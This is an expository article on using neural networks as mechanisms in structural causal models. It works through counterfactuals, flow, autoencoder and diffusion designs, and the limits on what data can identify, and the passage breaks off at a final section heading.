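# Neural networks as mechanisms in structural causal models, and how they are checked against expert equations

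## Structural causal models and the part a neural network plays in them

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of how the variables in a system get their values. It has one function for each variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and a random term for every influence the model leaves out. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced a precursor of these models, path analysis, in 1921, while trying to separate the effects of heredity, development and environment on the coat patterns of guinea pigs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later developed the general theory. Economists and epidemiologists use causal models to work out what a policy or a treatment would do, which they cannot determine from correlations in past records alone.

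People have usually written the functions themselves, often as weighted sums. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to learn the functions from data. A learned function can predict well and still differ from the equation a physicist or doctor would have written, and the difference matters when someone uses the model to decide what to do. Modellers therefore need a way to check how closely the two agree.

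### The model and its notation

Each variable xₖ in an SCM has an assignment of the form

xₖ := fₖ(paₖ, uₖ)

Here paₖ stands for the parents of xₖ, its direct causes among the modelled variables. The noise term of xₖ is uₖ, and its mechanism is the function fₖ. The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side produces the left, so rearranging the algebra does not turn an effect into a cause. Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child gives the causal graph. Modellers usually require a graph without loops, so that a computer can calculate the variables that have no parents first and then follow the arrows to calculate the rest.

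Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, made up a small SCM that serves well as an example. It produces images of handwritten digits, starting from the standard MNIST collection, and in it thicker strokes make a digit brighter. With T for stroke thickness, I for intensity (brightness) and X for the image, the mechanisms are:

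T := 0.5 + G

I := 191·σ(0.5U + 2T − 5) + 64

X := the digit D, redrawn with thickness T and intensity I

The noise term G follows a gamma distribution that makes the average thickness 2.5. U is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to between 0 and 1, so the intensity always lies between 64 and 255. D, the noise term of the image, is a whole handwritten digit, which determines everything about the image that thickness and intensity don't. The causal graph has arrows from T to I, T to X and I to X. Because the researchers chose every function, they know the right answer to every causal question about these digits. Researchers still build test data this way for that reason. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), for example, compares generative models on digits with several causal graphs.

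Most work on SCMs also assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) traces this assumption to a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The principle states that if two quantities are statistically dependent, a common cause, which may be one of the two, explains the dependence. Two dependent noise terms would therefore point to a common cause missing from the model.

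Such a hidden cause can distort the estimated effect of one variable on another. Let X := H + A and Y := X + H + B, where H, A and B are independent standard normal variables and H is unrecorded. In the data, Y rises by 1.5 on average for each unit of X, because a high X is partly a sign of a high H. Intervening to raise X by one unit raises Y by only 1. Any method that simply fits Y to X will estimate the effect as about 1.5, and more data will only bring the estimate closer to 1.5.

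### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

An SCM can answer three kinds of question, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate them with heart failure. The observational question is how likely heart failure is in a patient with a given blood pressure, which a good statistical model can answer. The interventional question is how that probability would change if doctors persuaded the patient to exercise regularly. The counterfactual question is whether this particular patient would have suffered heart failure if they had started exercising a year earlier.

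An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the mechanism of X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Setting a variable can have different implications from observing it. In the digits example, thicker strokes make digits brighter, so observing an intensity of 218 suggests that the strokes are thicker than average. But do(I = 218) removes the formula that made intensity depend on thickness, which leaves the distribution of thickness unchanged, with an average of 2.5.

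A counterfactual is what the outcome would have been, in a case that has already happened, if one variable had been different and all the noise terms the same. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that interventional questions are typically about future outcomes, while counterfactual questions are about the past. Predicting the effect of an intervention requires only the causal graph and each variable's probability distribution given its parents. Computing a counterfactual also requires the functions and the noise terms, and many different combinations of function and noise give the same distribution.

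*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues showing that, for almost all SCMs, observational data alone do not determine interventional or counterfactual quantities. Determining them requires assumptions, usually a causal graph with no hidden common causes.

### A counterfactual worked by hand

If a digit has stroke thickness T = 2.5 and intensity 180, we can use Pearl's procedure to work out how bright the same digit would have been if T had been 3. The procedure has three steps: abduction, action and prediction.

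Abduction means working out the noise from what was observed. Put the two observed values into the intensity mechanism:

180 = 191·σ(0.5U + 2·2.5 − 5) + 64

The thickness terms cancel, since 2·2.5 − 5 = 0, which leaves σ(0.5U) = 116/191 ≈ 0.607. The inverse of the logistic function is ln(p/(1 − p)), so 0.5U ≈ ln(0.607/0.393) ≈ 0.436 and U ≈ 0.87. A digit of this thickness with U = 0 would have an intensity of about 160. This digit is somewhat brighter, and U measures by how much.

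Action is the intervention. The mechanism for thickness gives way to the constant T := 3, and the noise keeps the value just found.

Prediction runs the altered model forward:

I = 191·σ(0.436 + 2·3 − 5) + 64 = 191·σ(1.436) + 64 ≈ 218

The digit would have had an intensity of about 218. The image mechanism produces the counterfactual picture by redrawing the original digit D with thickness 3 and that intensity, so a seven stays a seven in the same handwriting.

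The plain intervention do(T = 3) draws fresh noise for every digit, so it gives a distribution of intensities instead of a single number. Half of all digits would be brighter than about 204, and roughly two thirds would fall between 183 and 220. The counterfactual is a single number only because the formula rises steadily with U, so each intensity at a given thickness can come from only one value of U. If several noise values could have produced the same observation, abduction gives a probability distribution over them, and the counterfactual is also a distribution.

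### Expert equations

The calculation required the formula. An expert equation is a mechanism that someone has written down from knowledge of the field, and some of these equations are much better supported than others.

Some mechanisms are physical laws. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) describe two computer-controlled laboratory devices they built to test algorithms on real systems with well-understood physics. One is a tunnel in which light passes through two rotating polarizers. Under Malus's law, the fraction of light that gets through is proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the polarizers' angles. Half as much light passes when the angles differ by 45 degrees as when the polarizers line up, and none should pass at 90 degrees. Real polarizers leak a little, so *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025),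 which uses a tunnel of the same design, adds a small positive constant to the squared cosine. The sensors also add noise.

Others are formulas that a field has fitted to its measurements. Ecologists often use R = R₀·Q^((T − T₀)/10) to describe how soil or plant respiration rises with temperature. Here T is now a temperature, R₀ is the respiration at a reference temperature T₀, and Q is the factor by which respiration grows with each 10 °C of warming. The exponential shape is a convenient simplification and the value of Q comes from data, so the formula is most trustworthy near the conditions in which those data were collected.

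A threshold rule is even cruder. A simple hydrological model may count precipitation as snow when the air is colder than 0 °C and as rain otherwise. This only approximates the weather, but when a machine or an official actually follows a rule, that rule is the exact mechanism. For example, the onboard computer in the causal chambers can set a fan or a lamp using any function of the sensor readings that the user programs.

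These differences matter when a learned function and an expert equation disagree. A network that departs from Malus's law in a clean optical experiment is almost certainly wrong, but a departure from a fitted respiration curve may reflect a real effect that the curve omits. Even for their own devices, Gamella and colleagues offer only approximate models, of increasing fidelity, for the harder processes, such as how the camera forms an image.

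Often there is no equation. Schölkopf and colleagues remark that it usually takes an intelligent human to come up with a system of differential equations, whereas a statistical model can be learned from data. Poinsot, Leite and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models*, note that modellers rarely have a complete SCM and that experimental data are hard to get. Modellers tend to have a table of observations and a causal graph instead.

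Medical imaging is a typical case. *Causal Spatio-Temporal Neural Distance Fields for Counterfactual Cardiac Anatomy* (2026) models how the shape of the beating heart depends on traits such as age and sex. The paper bases each edge of its causal graph on published cardiovascular research, but acknowledges that not every edge is firmly causal. The model uses a neural network for the function from those traits to a moving three-dimensional heart, because nobody could write that function by hand.

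### When a network takes the place of the formula

A neural network is a function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training changes the weights step by step so that the network's outputs come closer to the data.

Neural networks appeal to modellers without equations because they are flexible. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that linear regression suits only linear relationships, while a large enough network can approximate almost any sensible relation between input and output. The best-known result of this kind, the universal approximation theorem, states that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial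 Intelligence* (2026) sketches the reason. A unit with a very large weight acts almost like a step, the difference of two steps is a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can approximate any curve. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a finite dataset will find them, and it does not apply outside the chosen region.

The network replaces fₖ in an SCM, taking the parents and a noise value as input and returning the variable. Pawlowski and colleagues trained such a model, called a deep structural causal model, on the digits without giving it the intensity formula. Abduction, action and prediction proceed as before, but each step now uses the learned function. This matters because datasets include variables such as thickness and intensity but never the noise U, which has to be inferred from the learned function.

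Suppose a network has learned 0.5U + 1.5T − 3.75 inside the logistic function, where the true formula has 0.5U + 2T − 5. At thickness 2.5 the two agree, and abduction again gives U ≈ 0.87. At thickness 3 the network returns about 210 instead of 218. This error would at least be visible in the data, because the network would generally make thick digits too dim.

Other errors leave no trace there, so it helps to keep three questions apart.

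Held-out observations can show whether the network fits the data. For the digits, this means checking whether it reproduces the spread of intensities at each thickness.

A network that fits the data well may still predict the effects of interventions incorrectly. In the earlier example with the unrecorded cause H, a network could reproduce the spread of Y at every value of X and still estimate the effect of raising X by one unit as 1.5 instead of 1. An intervention can also move a variable outside its support, the range of values that occur in the training data, and the data do not constrain the network's output there.

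A neural network can match the data without having learned the expert's function. Suppose we replace U with −U in the true intensity formula whenever the thickness exceeds 2.75. Because U is standard normal, and so symmetric around zero, the altered formula gives the same distribution of data as the original, and the same distribution of intensities under do(T = 3) or any other intervention on thickness. But for the digit worked out above, it predicts an intensity of about 186 instead of 218, which makes a digit that was bright for its thickness dim for its thickness. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) warn practitioners about such pairs of mechanisms in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*. The conditions that rule them out have to be established by proof.

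Even a network that produces the right numbers does not give an expert a readable formula. *EML-CD* (2026) criticizes methods that learn causal structure for leaving open which functional form connects a cause to its effect. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold causal generative models*, Almodóvar, Elizo and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about deep causal models, whose graphs are easy to inspect but whose functions are hard to audit. They recommend checking that a learned mechanism reproduces the observed distribution and that the noise it infers is independent of the parents. Failing either check shows that the model is wrong, but they caution that passing both does not confirm that it has captured the true SCM. The altered digit formula, for example, would pass both.

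## Network designs for a mechanism, and how they are trained

Because data never include the noise, the designer of a neural mechanism must decide how the noise enters the function and how abduction will recover it from an observed case. Some networks, such as CausalGAN (2018), could simulate interventions before 2020, but Pawlowski and colleagues noted that none offered a practical way to perform abduction. Their deep structural causal models provided one, and Poinsot and colleagues still use the classification from that work, which groups mechanisms by how easily they can be inverted.

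Five designs are common. Additive noise models and normalizing flows suit variables that are single numbers, such as the brightness of a digit. Variational autoencoders, adversarially trained generators and diffusion models mostly produce images.

### Additive noise, fitted by least squares

The simplest design gives the network only the parents and adds the noise to its output:

x := f(pa) + u

Training adjusts the weights to make the average of (x − f(pa))² over the dataset as small as possible. With enough data, f(pa) approaches the average of x among cases with those parents. Abduction is then a subtraction, u = x − f(pa), and the counterfactual for new parent values pa′ is

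x′ = x + f(pa′) − f(pa)

Under do(X = x) the constant takes the network's place, as it does in every design that gives each variable its own network.

The design assumes that the noise has the same spread whatever the parents are. The digits break this assumption because the logistic function compresses differences in intensity among the brightest digits. For the digit with thickness 2.5 and intensity 180, the average intensity at that thickness is 159.5, so a perfectly fitted additive model gives a noise value of 20.5. At thickness 3, the average is about 202, and the model predicts 222 instead of the true 218. At thickness 4, the average is about 245, and the model predicts about 265, which is above the formula's ceiling of 255, instead of the true 249. More data would not help, since the fitted averages are already exact.

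*FlexCausal* (2026) keeps the subtraction but relaxes the assumption that the noise is Gaussian. Inside an image autoencoder, it computes each concept's noise as a residual and fits a separate normalizing flow to each concept's residuals. The noise distribution can therefore have several peaks, but it still cannot change with the parents.

### Conditional normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns simple noise, usually standard normal, into data. A conditional flow also takes the parents as inputs, and they determine the shape of the transformation:

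x := f(u; pa), with f invertible in u

Invertibility gives an exact formula for the probability density of an observation. For a single number it is

p(x | pa) = p(u) / |∂f/∂u|, where u = f⁻¹(x; pa)

The derivative measures how much f stretches the noise at that point. Where f stretches the noise more, the same probability covers a wider range of x, so the density is lower. When x is a list of numbers, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces the single derivative.

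The true digit formula is an example of a flow. At thickness 2.5 and intensity 180, the noise is 0.87, and the normal density at that value is about 0.273. The derivative of intensity with respect to noise there is 191 × 0.607 × 0.393 × 0.5 ≈ 22.8, so the density of the intensity is 0.273/22.8 ≈ 0.012, or roughly a 1.2% chance per unit of intensity.

Training maximizes the sum of log p(x | pa) over the dataset. The modeller runs the flow backwards for abduction, which returns one exact noise value, then forwards with that value and the new parents for prediction.

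How flexible a flow is depends on the transformation. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Autoregressive Flows*, used the affine form

x := e^(s(pa))·u + t(pa)

where s and t are neural networks. Setting s to zero brings back the additive model. Otherwise the noise can grow or shrink with the parents, which is an improvement, but its distribution keeps the same shape. Normal noise yields a bell curve at every value of the parents and never two peaks. Adding layers does not help, because a stack of affine layers with the same variable order is again affine. Spline flows, which bend the noise along a learned curve, remove this restriction.

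A flow cannot represent a mechanism in which two noise values lead to the same outcome. Suppose x := (pa + u)², and we observe x = 4 with pa = 0. The noise may have been 2 or −2, so raising pa to 1 would give either 9 or 1. A flow can fit the distribution of x, but it will return only one noise value and one counterfactual, without indicating that another was possible.

Flows are also harder to use on images, because they need as many noise values as there are pixels and every layer has to work at full size. *The Causal Round Trip* (2025) says that flows have zero reconstruction error by construction, but that the need for a computable determinant heavily constrains their architecture.

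### Variational autoencoders for images

A variational autoencoder avoids the full-size inversion by splitting the noise in two. A short code z describes the general look of the image, and pixel noise v covers the rest:

x := μ(z; pa) + σ·v

The network μ, called the decoder, draws a picture from the code and the parents. Computing the exact likelihood would mean averaging over every possible code, which is too expensive. Training therefore adds a second network, the encoder, which takes an image and its parents and returns a distribution q over the codes that could have produced it. The two networks together maximize a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

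log p(x | pa) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z, pa)] − KL(q(z | x, pa) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from the encoder's codes. The second is a penalty that grows as those codes move away from p(z), the simple distribution used to generate new images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same.

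For abduction, the modeller draws a code from the encoder and computes the pixel noise as v = (x − μ(z; pa))/σ. If σ is constant, the counterfactual image is

x′ = x + μ(z; pa′) − μ(z; pa)

This applies the additive formula to each pixel. The model generates the image twice, once with the old parent values and once with the new ones, and adds the difference to the original image. This preserves fine detail even when the decoder's outputs are blurry. However, any detail the decoder fails to reproduce stays in place, even if it should have moved.

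An intervention on a parent passes through the other mechanisms before it reaches the decoder. If someone sets the thickness of a digit, the intensity mechanism updates the brightness, and the decoder then receives both values.

The encoder only approximates the true noise distribution, and the objective does not guarantee that the code leaves out information about the parents. Pawlowski and colleagues warned that a network may fail to separate the roles of its inputs, although they did not see this in their experiments.

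### The first experiments: digits and brain scans

Pawlowski and colleagues tested these designs on the digits, using flows for thickness and intensity and a variational autoencoder with a 16-number code for the image. They compared three models. The "independent" model had no arrows between thickness, intensity and image. The "conditional" model let the image depend on thickness and intensity but left out the arrow from thickness to intensity. The "full" model used the true graph.

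The full model predicted intensity better when it was given the thickness. The average log-density rose from −5.19 to −4.30, which makes a typical observed intensity about 2.4 times as probable. The researchers then used each model to generate every digit as it would have looked with its thickness increased by 2, and compared the results with the true counterfactual images. The mean error per pixel was 41.6 for the independent model, 31.8 for the conditional model and 17.6 for the full model.

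Choosing between the models by their training objective would have favored the conditional model, even though its counterfactuals were nearly twice as far off as the full model's. The conditional model reached a higher lower bound on the average log-likelihood per digit (about −5,527, compared with about −5,693 for the full model) because it scored better on the image, which dominates the total.

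The test gives only limited evidence about recovering a mechanism, for two reasons. First, the intensity flow was a logistic function of shifted and rescaled noise, which is close to the form of the true formula, so the network had little left to learn. Second, adding 2 to the thickness of an average digit brings it to 4.5, which only about one digit in 200 exceeds. At that thickness, the true intensity is between about 246 and 254 for almost any noise value, so a model could get the intensity right without recovering the noise well.

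The second experiment used 13,750 brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The other variables were age, sex, total brain volume and the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities at the centre of the brain. The model's counterfactuals looked plausible. Raising a person's age shrank the brain slightly and enlarged the ventricles, while the folds of the cortex stayed recognizable. No true counterfactual exists for a real patient, so the researchers could only judge the pictures by eye. They suggested that a second scan of the same person years later could roughly check the effect of age.

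### Adversarially trained generators

A generator can be any network that turns noise and parents into an image:

x := f(u; pa)

It needs neither an inverse nor a likelihood. Instead, a second network D, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image is real, and the two networks train against each other:

min over f, max over D: E[log D(x; pa)] + E[log(1 − D(f(u; pa); pa))]

The discriminator improves at telling real images from generated ones, and the generator improves at producing images that pass as real.

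Interventions are easy to simulate by fixing the chosen variable, drawing fresh noise and running the generators in causal order. Counterfactuals are harder because they require the noise behind a given image, which this objective provides no way to recover. Pawlowski and colleagues proposed training an encoder alongside the generator. The discriminator then compares a real image and its encoded noise with a generated image and the noise that produced it. They did not test the idea, but Dash and Sharma later tested it on the same digits and obtained comparable results.

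The alternative is rejection sampling, which draws noise at random and keeps only the draws that reproduce the observation. This works when a variable has a few possible values, but practically no draw will match a photograph. According to Poinsot and colleagues, by 2024 nobody had compared the computational demands and accuracy of rejection sampling with those of a learned encoder, and most of the adversarial methods they surveyed had no abduction procedure.

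Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022), in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, prove that for any SCM whose variables take finitely many values, some neural model with the same graph matches all its observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions. The model uses ordinary feedforward networks with noise uniform between 0 and 1. The theorem shows only that such a model exists, so training may still settle on a different one that fits the data equally well. Parafita and Vitrià (2020), in *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs*, preferred maximum likelihood to adversarial training because adversarial training is harder to stabilize and can collapse onto a narrow range of outputs.

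### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A closely related version, called rectified flow, has a particularly simple formula. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, describe it as a straight path between an image x and a noise pattern ε:

z_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

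At t = 0 the path is at the image and at t = 1 it is at pure noise. The network V takes a point on the path, the time t and the parents, and learns to predict the direction of travel, ε − x. Training minimizes the average squared error

E‖V(z_t, t, pa) − (ε − x)‖²

To generate an image, the model starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted directions to t = 0. For a counterfactual, it first maps the observed image to a noise pattern under the original parents, a step called inversion, and then generates an image from that noise under the new parents. With 32 steps in each direction, a counterfactual takes 64 runs of the network. Because each step is an approximation, the result does not quite reproduce the original image even when the parents have not changed.

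Vishnubhatla and colleagues distinguish inversion from abduction. Inversion finds an input from which the generator reproduces the image. This counts as abduction only if the generator is the image's mechanism in the SCM, which is doubtful when the generator is a ready-made image model not trained for that role. One team has shown that the counterfactuals are identifiable under a special training condition, which ready-made models do not meet.

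They also tested a direct method that skips the inversion. It moves the original image by the difference between the directions predicted under the new and old parents, averaged over several random noise patterns. If the parents have not changed, the difference is zero and the image does not change.

They used both methods to enlarge the ventricles in brain scans from ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease. Inversion produced 82.1% of the requested change and the direct method 46.8%. But when they then tried to restore the original volume, inversion's images were much further from the original scans, with a perceptual distance of 0.43 against 0.05 for the direct method. Inversion also produced unstable images in 15 of 273 cases, and the direct method in none. A doctor who wants to see the full effect of a change might accept this damage, but it makes inversion unsuitable for comparing the rest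 of the anatomy.

The same work compared several designs on photographs of celebrities. The hardest task was changing whether a person is bald, and a classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. The variational autoencoder scored 0.004, a hierarchical version with several layers of codes 0.122, an adversarial generator 0.340, and an adapted Stable Diffusion model with inversion 0.497. These scores do not isolate the effect of the design, because the diffusion model had already been trained on a vast collection of web images.

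To compare the two editing methods more fairly, the researchers trained one model from scratch and applied both methods to it. With equal computation, the direct method made the requested change more reliably on all four attributes, so the ranking from the brain scans does not hold generally. The model also often returned nearly the same face regardless of who was in the photograph, and neither score detected this flaw.

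### One network for each variable, or one for all

Pawlowski and colleagues trained a separate mechanism for each variable. Parafita and Vitrià turned this approach into a general specification. Each variable has its own unit, which can use any design able to sample the variable given its parents, compute the log-likelihood of an observed value, and infer the noise. The log-likelihood of a whole case is the sum of the units' log-likelihoods, so all the units can train at once. An intervention replaces one unit's sampling step with a constant.

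Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, object that separate networks need many parameters and accumulate errors along long causal paths. They use a single flow that converts all the variables into all the noise terms, as Khemakhem and colleagues do in their model, CAREFL. The variables enter in causal order, and each noise term may depend only on its own variable and earlier ones. CAREFL needs only this order, but Javaloy and colleagues can also build in the causal graph by removing every connection that does not correspond to an arrow.

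A chain of three variables shows why the direction of the network matters:

x₁ := u₁

x₂ := 2x₁ + u₂

x₃ := 3x₂ + u₃

Solving for the noise gives u₃ = x₃ − 3x₂, which involves only x₃ and its parent x₂, while solving for the variable gives x₃ = 6u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃, which involves every noise term upstream. A network that maps data to noise therefore has fewer dependencies to learn. It can also match the graph's dependencies exactly if it has only one layer. With two layers, the first mixes x₁ into the intermediate value for x₂, and the second can pass it on to u₃, a dependence the graph rules out.

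Javaloy and colleagues tested these choices on a four-variable chain. Networks running from noise to data needed at least three layers, the length of the chain's longest path, to capture the system. Networks running from data to noise fitted the observations well, and building in the graph improved their estimates of causal effects. The one-layer network from data to noise, with the graph built in, did best on every measure. Penalizing forbidden dependencies helped the other versions but slowed training.

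The winning design is closer to separate networks than it looks. Each noise term depends on one variable and its parents, exactly as in a set of conditional flows, and the model has to generate variables one at a time in causal order.

The researchers then compared this design with CAREFL and VACA, a variational autoencoder built on a graph neural network. Two of them had helped develop VACA. They trained each model on 20,000 simulated cases, and the table gives averages over five runs. Lower values are better throughout.

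| Simulated system | Model | Misfit to the data (KL) | Error in average effects | Error in counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, 3 variables | Causal normalizing flow | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| | CAREFL | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| | VACA | 7.71 | 4.78 | 4.19 |
| Linear chain, 5 variables | Causal normalizing flow | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| | CAREFL | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| | VACA | 17.31 | 5.95 | 6.06 |
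| Two joined chains, 9 variables | Causal normalizing flow | 1.51 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| | CAREFL | 1.51 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| | VACA | 53.66 | 0.39 | 0.82 |

On the five-variable chain, CAREFL fitted the data at least as well as the causal normalizing flow, but its counterfactual errors were almost six times as large. The causal normalizing flow did better because it knew the graph, and the fit to the data did not reflect this advantage. In a further experiment, giving the flow the wrong noise distribution (Laplace instead of normal) also worsened its fit but barely affected its estimates of effects and counterfactuals. Replacing the affine layer with a spline improved the fit and both kinds of estimate.

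All of these systems suit flows because their functions are smooth and invertible and their noise terms are independent. In the triangle and the linear chain, the noise is added or subtracted, which an affine flow represents exactly. The results show which flow to choose when its assumptions hold, but provide little evidence about messier data.

**Interventions in a single network.** When each variable has its own network, do(X = x) replaces the network for X with the constant x. A single network for all variables has no separate part to replace, so Javaloy and colleagues change the noise. They compute all the noise terms from the data, set X to x, recompute only X's noise term, and use the network to map the noise terms back to data.

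In the chain above, suppose that x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5 and x₃ = 16, so the noise terms are 1, 3 and 1. To simulate do(x₂ = 0), the second noise term must change to 0 − 2·1 = −2, which cancels the influence of x₁ on x₂. Running the model forward then gives x₃ = 6·1 + 3·(−2) + 1 = 1, the same as the original equation, 3·0 + 1 = 1. The method can only simulate interventions that set a variable to a value the learned mechanism could produce given that variable's parents.

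VACA instead cuts the connections leading into the chosen variable, which can give wrong answers. Javaloy and colleagues give a system in which x₂ := x₁²·u₂ and x₃ := 2x₁ + x₂/x₁ + x₂/x₁² + u₃. A two-layer network can reproduce it perfectly by storing partial results in its middle layer. With x₁ = 2 and u₃ = 0, the intervention do(x₂ = 4) should give x₃ = 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Cutting the connections puts 4 into the middle layer where a different quantity is needed, so the network outputs 12. CAREFL's original software had a separate error and computed interventions correctly only for variables without parents. The comparison above used a corrected version.

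**Hidden common causes.** Causal normalizing flows assume independent noise terms, and training by maximum likelihood does not check this assumption. Parafita and Vitrià allow for a hidden common cause by giving two units a shared noise input and averaging over random draws of it. *Flow IV* (2025) uses flows with an instrumental variable, which influences a treatment but affects the outcome only through that treatment. One flow models the variables, and a second models the joint distribution of the treatment's and the outcome's noise terms, which allows these terms to be dependent.

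### Discrete variables

Many variables, such as whether a patient recovers, have only a few possible values. A network for such a variable usually outputs a probability for each value, and training maximizes the log-probability of the values that occurred. As with the altered digit formula, matching these probabilities does not determine what would have happened to an individual.

Suppose that 40% of untreated patients and 60% of treated patients recover, and let U be noise spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under one mechanism, an untreated patient recovers if U is below 0.4 and a treated patient recovers if U is below 0.6. A second mechanism has the same rule for untreated patients, but a treated patient recovers if U is above 0.4. Both mechanisms give the same recovery rates, so even a perfect randomized trial could not distinguish them. But they differ on what would have happened with treatment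 to an untreated patient who recovered. Since U was below 0.4, this patient would certainly have recovered under the first mechanism and certainly not under the second.

Xia and colleagues illustrate the problem with a casino. Each day it has a good, an average and a bad slot machine, with winning chances of 60%, 40% and 20%. In one model, the casino predicts which machine a customer will choose and makes that one the average machine. Customers win 40% of the time on the machine they choose, and would also win 40% of the time if someone assigned them a machine at random. A simpler model, in which every machine always pays out 40% of the time, gives the same two win rates. But in the first model, a customer who chose machine 2 would have had a 60% chance on machine 0, and in the simpler one only 40%. The causal graph can be used to tell these two models apart. If the graph shows no hidden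 cause shared by the customer's choice and the payout, it excludes the casino that predicts choices. The two treatment mechanisms can't be told apart this way because they have the same graph.

To compute a counterfactual anyway, a modeller has to choose how noise maps to outcomes. Pawlowski and colleagues recommend the Gumbel-max rule. The network gives each value l a score λ_l, the model adds independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score, and the largest total wins:

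y := the value l with the largest λ_l + u_l

The noise that fits an observed value is easy to sample from its exact distribution. The rule is also stable in a sensible way, because an outcome stays the same if a change raises the odds of only that outcome. With two outcomes, the rule reduces to a single threshold. This rule, rather than the data, implies that the patient above would also have recovered with treatment.

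Javaloy and colleagues instead number the values of a discrete variable and add random noise between 0 and 1 to each number. This makes the variable continuous, so a flow can model it, and rounding down recovers the original value. The flow then matches low noise with low numbers, which is reasonable for ordered values such as school grades. For categories with no natural order, the counterfactuals can depend on the arbitrary numbering, whereas the Gumbel-max rule gives the same answers under any numbering.

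The choice matters in their application, a German credit dataset with seven discrete features. They trained classifiers to predict credit risk and measured how much each prediction would change if the applicant's sex were different. A support vector machine that used every feature except sex had an unfairness score of 2.78. One that used the noise terms recovered by the flow, except the one for sex, scored 0.00, and accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 69.8%. But the same flow also generated the counterfactual applicants for the test. A different rule for the discrete features could fit the data equally well and produce different applicants, and the classifier's unfairness score might then be higher.

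*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes that the modeller make this kind of choice explicitly, instead of leaving it to the network's architecture. It defines counterfactual models that are mathematically equivalent to SCMs, and the modeller specifies these models through what the paper calls normalizations.

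## What data can and cannot determine about a mechanism

A network can be flexible enough to represent the true mechanism and still fail to learn it, even from unlimited data. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) therefore distinguish expressivity from learnability. The theorem that every SCM with finitely many values per variable has a matching neural model concerns only expressivity. Training on observational data fits the networks only to the observational probabilities. Many sets of networks match those probabilities, and they can give different predictions for the same intervention.

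### The causal hierarchy theorem

Suppose X and Y each equal 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they agree in 80% of cases. In one SCM that fits these data, a coin toss determines X, and Y copies X with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the opposite value. In another, the coin toss determines Y, and X copies Y in the same way. Under do(X = 1), the probability that Y = 1 is 0.8 in the first SCM but 0.5 in the second.

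Hidden common causes widen the range of possible answers. For example, if X is already 1 in half of all cases, do(X = 1) changes nothing in that half. If Y is 1 in 80% of those cases, they contribute 0.4 to P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). The data don't show what Y would have been in the other half if X had been 1. Y might have been 1 in none of those cases or in all of them, so the probability can be anything from 0.4 to 0.9.

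The causal hierarchy theorem, the result by Bareinboim and colleagues mentioned earlier, generalizes this example. It also shows that for almost every SCM, even complete interventional data leave some counterfactual questions open. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so an SCM drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one. Xia, Lee and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when the rival models consist of neural networks, so using a larger network does not remove this limit.

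The theorem does not measure how much the rival models disagree. It also applies only to what the data determine without further assumptions, such as a causal graph.

### What the causal graph adds

Xia, Lee and colleagues build a graph into a neural model by giving each network only its variable's parents and noise as inputs. Two variables share a noise input only if the graph shows a hidden common cause between them. Every model built this way obeys the graph's restrictions on interventions, and at least one matches all the interventional probabilities of the true SCM.

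In the example, if the graph has a single arrow from X to Y and no hidden cause, the only possible answer is 0.8. More generally, if the graph has no hidden common causes, the observational data determine the effect of every intervention. A neural model that fits those data predicts the effects correctly even if its functions and noise differ from the true ones. Correct predictions about interventions are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the expert's mechanism.

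If the graph includes hidden common causes, the data determine only some effects. Suppose a hidden cause affects both X and Y. If X acts directly on Y, the effect of X on Y is not identifiable. But it is identifiable if X acts on Y only through a recorded variable Z that the hidden cause does not affect. The data then show the effect of X on Z directly, and comparing cases with the same X but different Z shows the effect of Z on Y. Combining the two gives the effect of X on Y.

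Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for turning expressions about interventions into expressions about observations, can settle by algebra whether an effect is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the data determine it. Xia, Lee and colleagues prove that an effect is identifiable within their neural models exactly when it is identifiable from the graph and the data in general. Restricting the search to neural networks therefore does not change which effects are identifiable.

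### Searching for models that disagree

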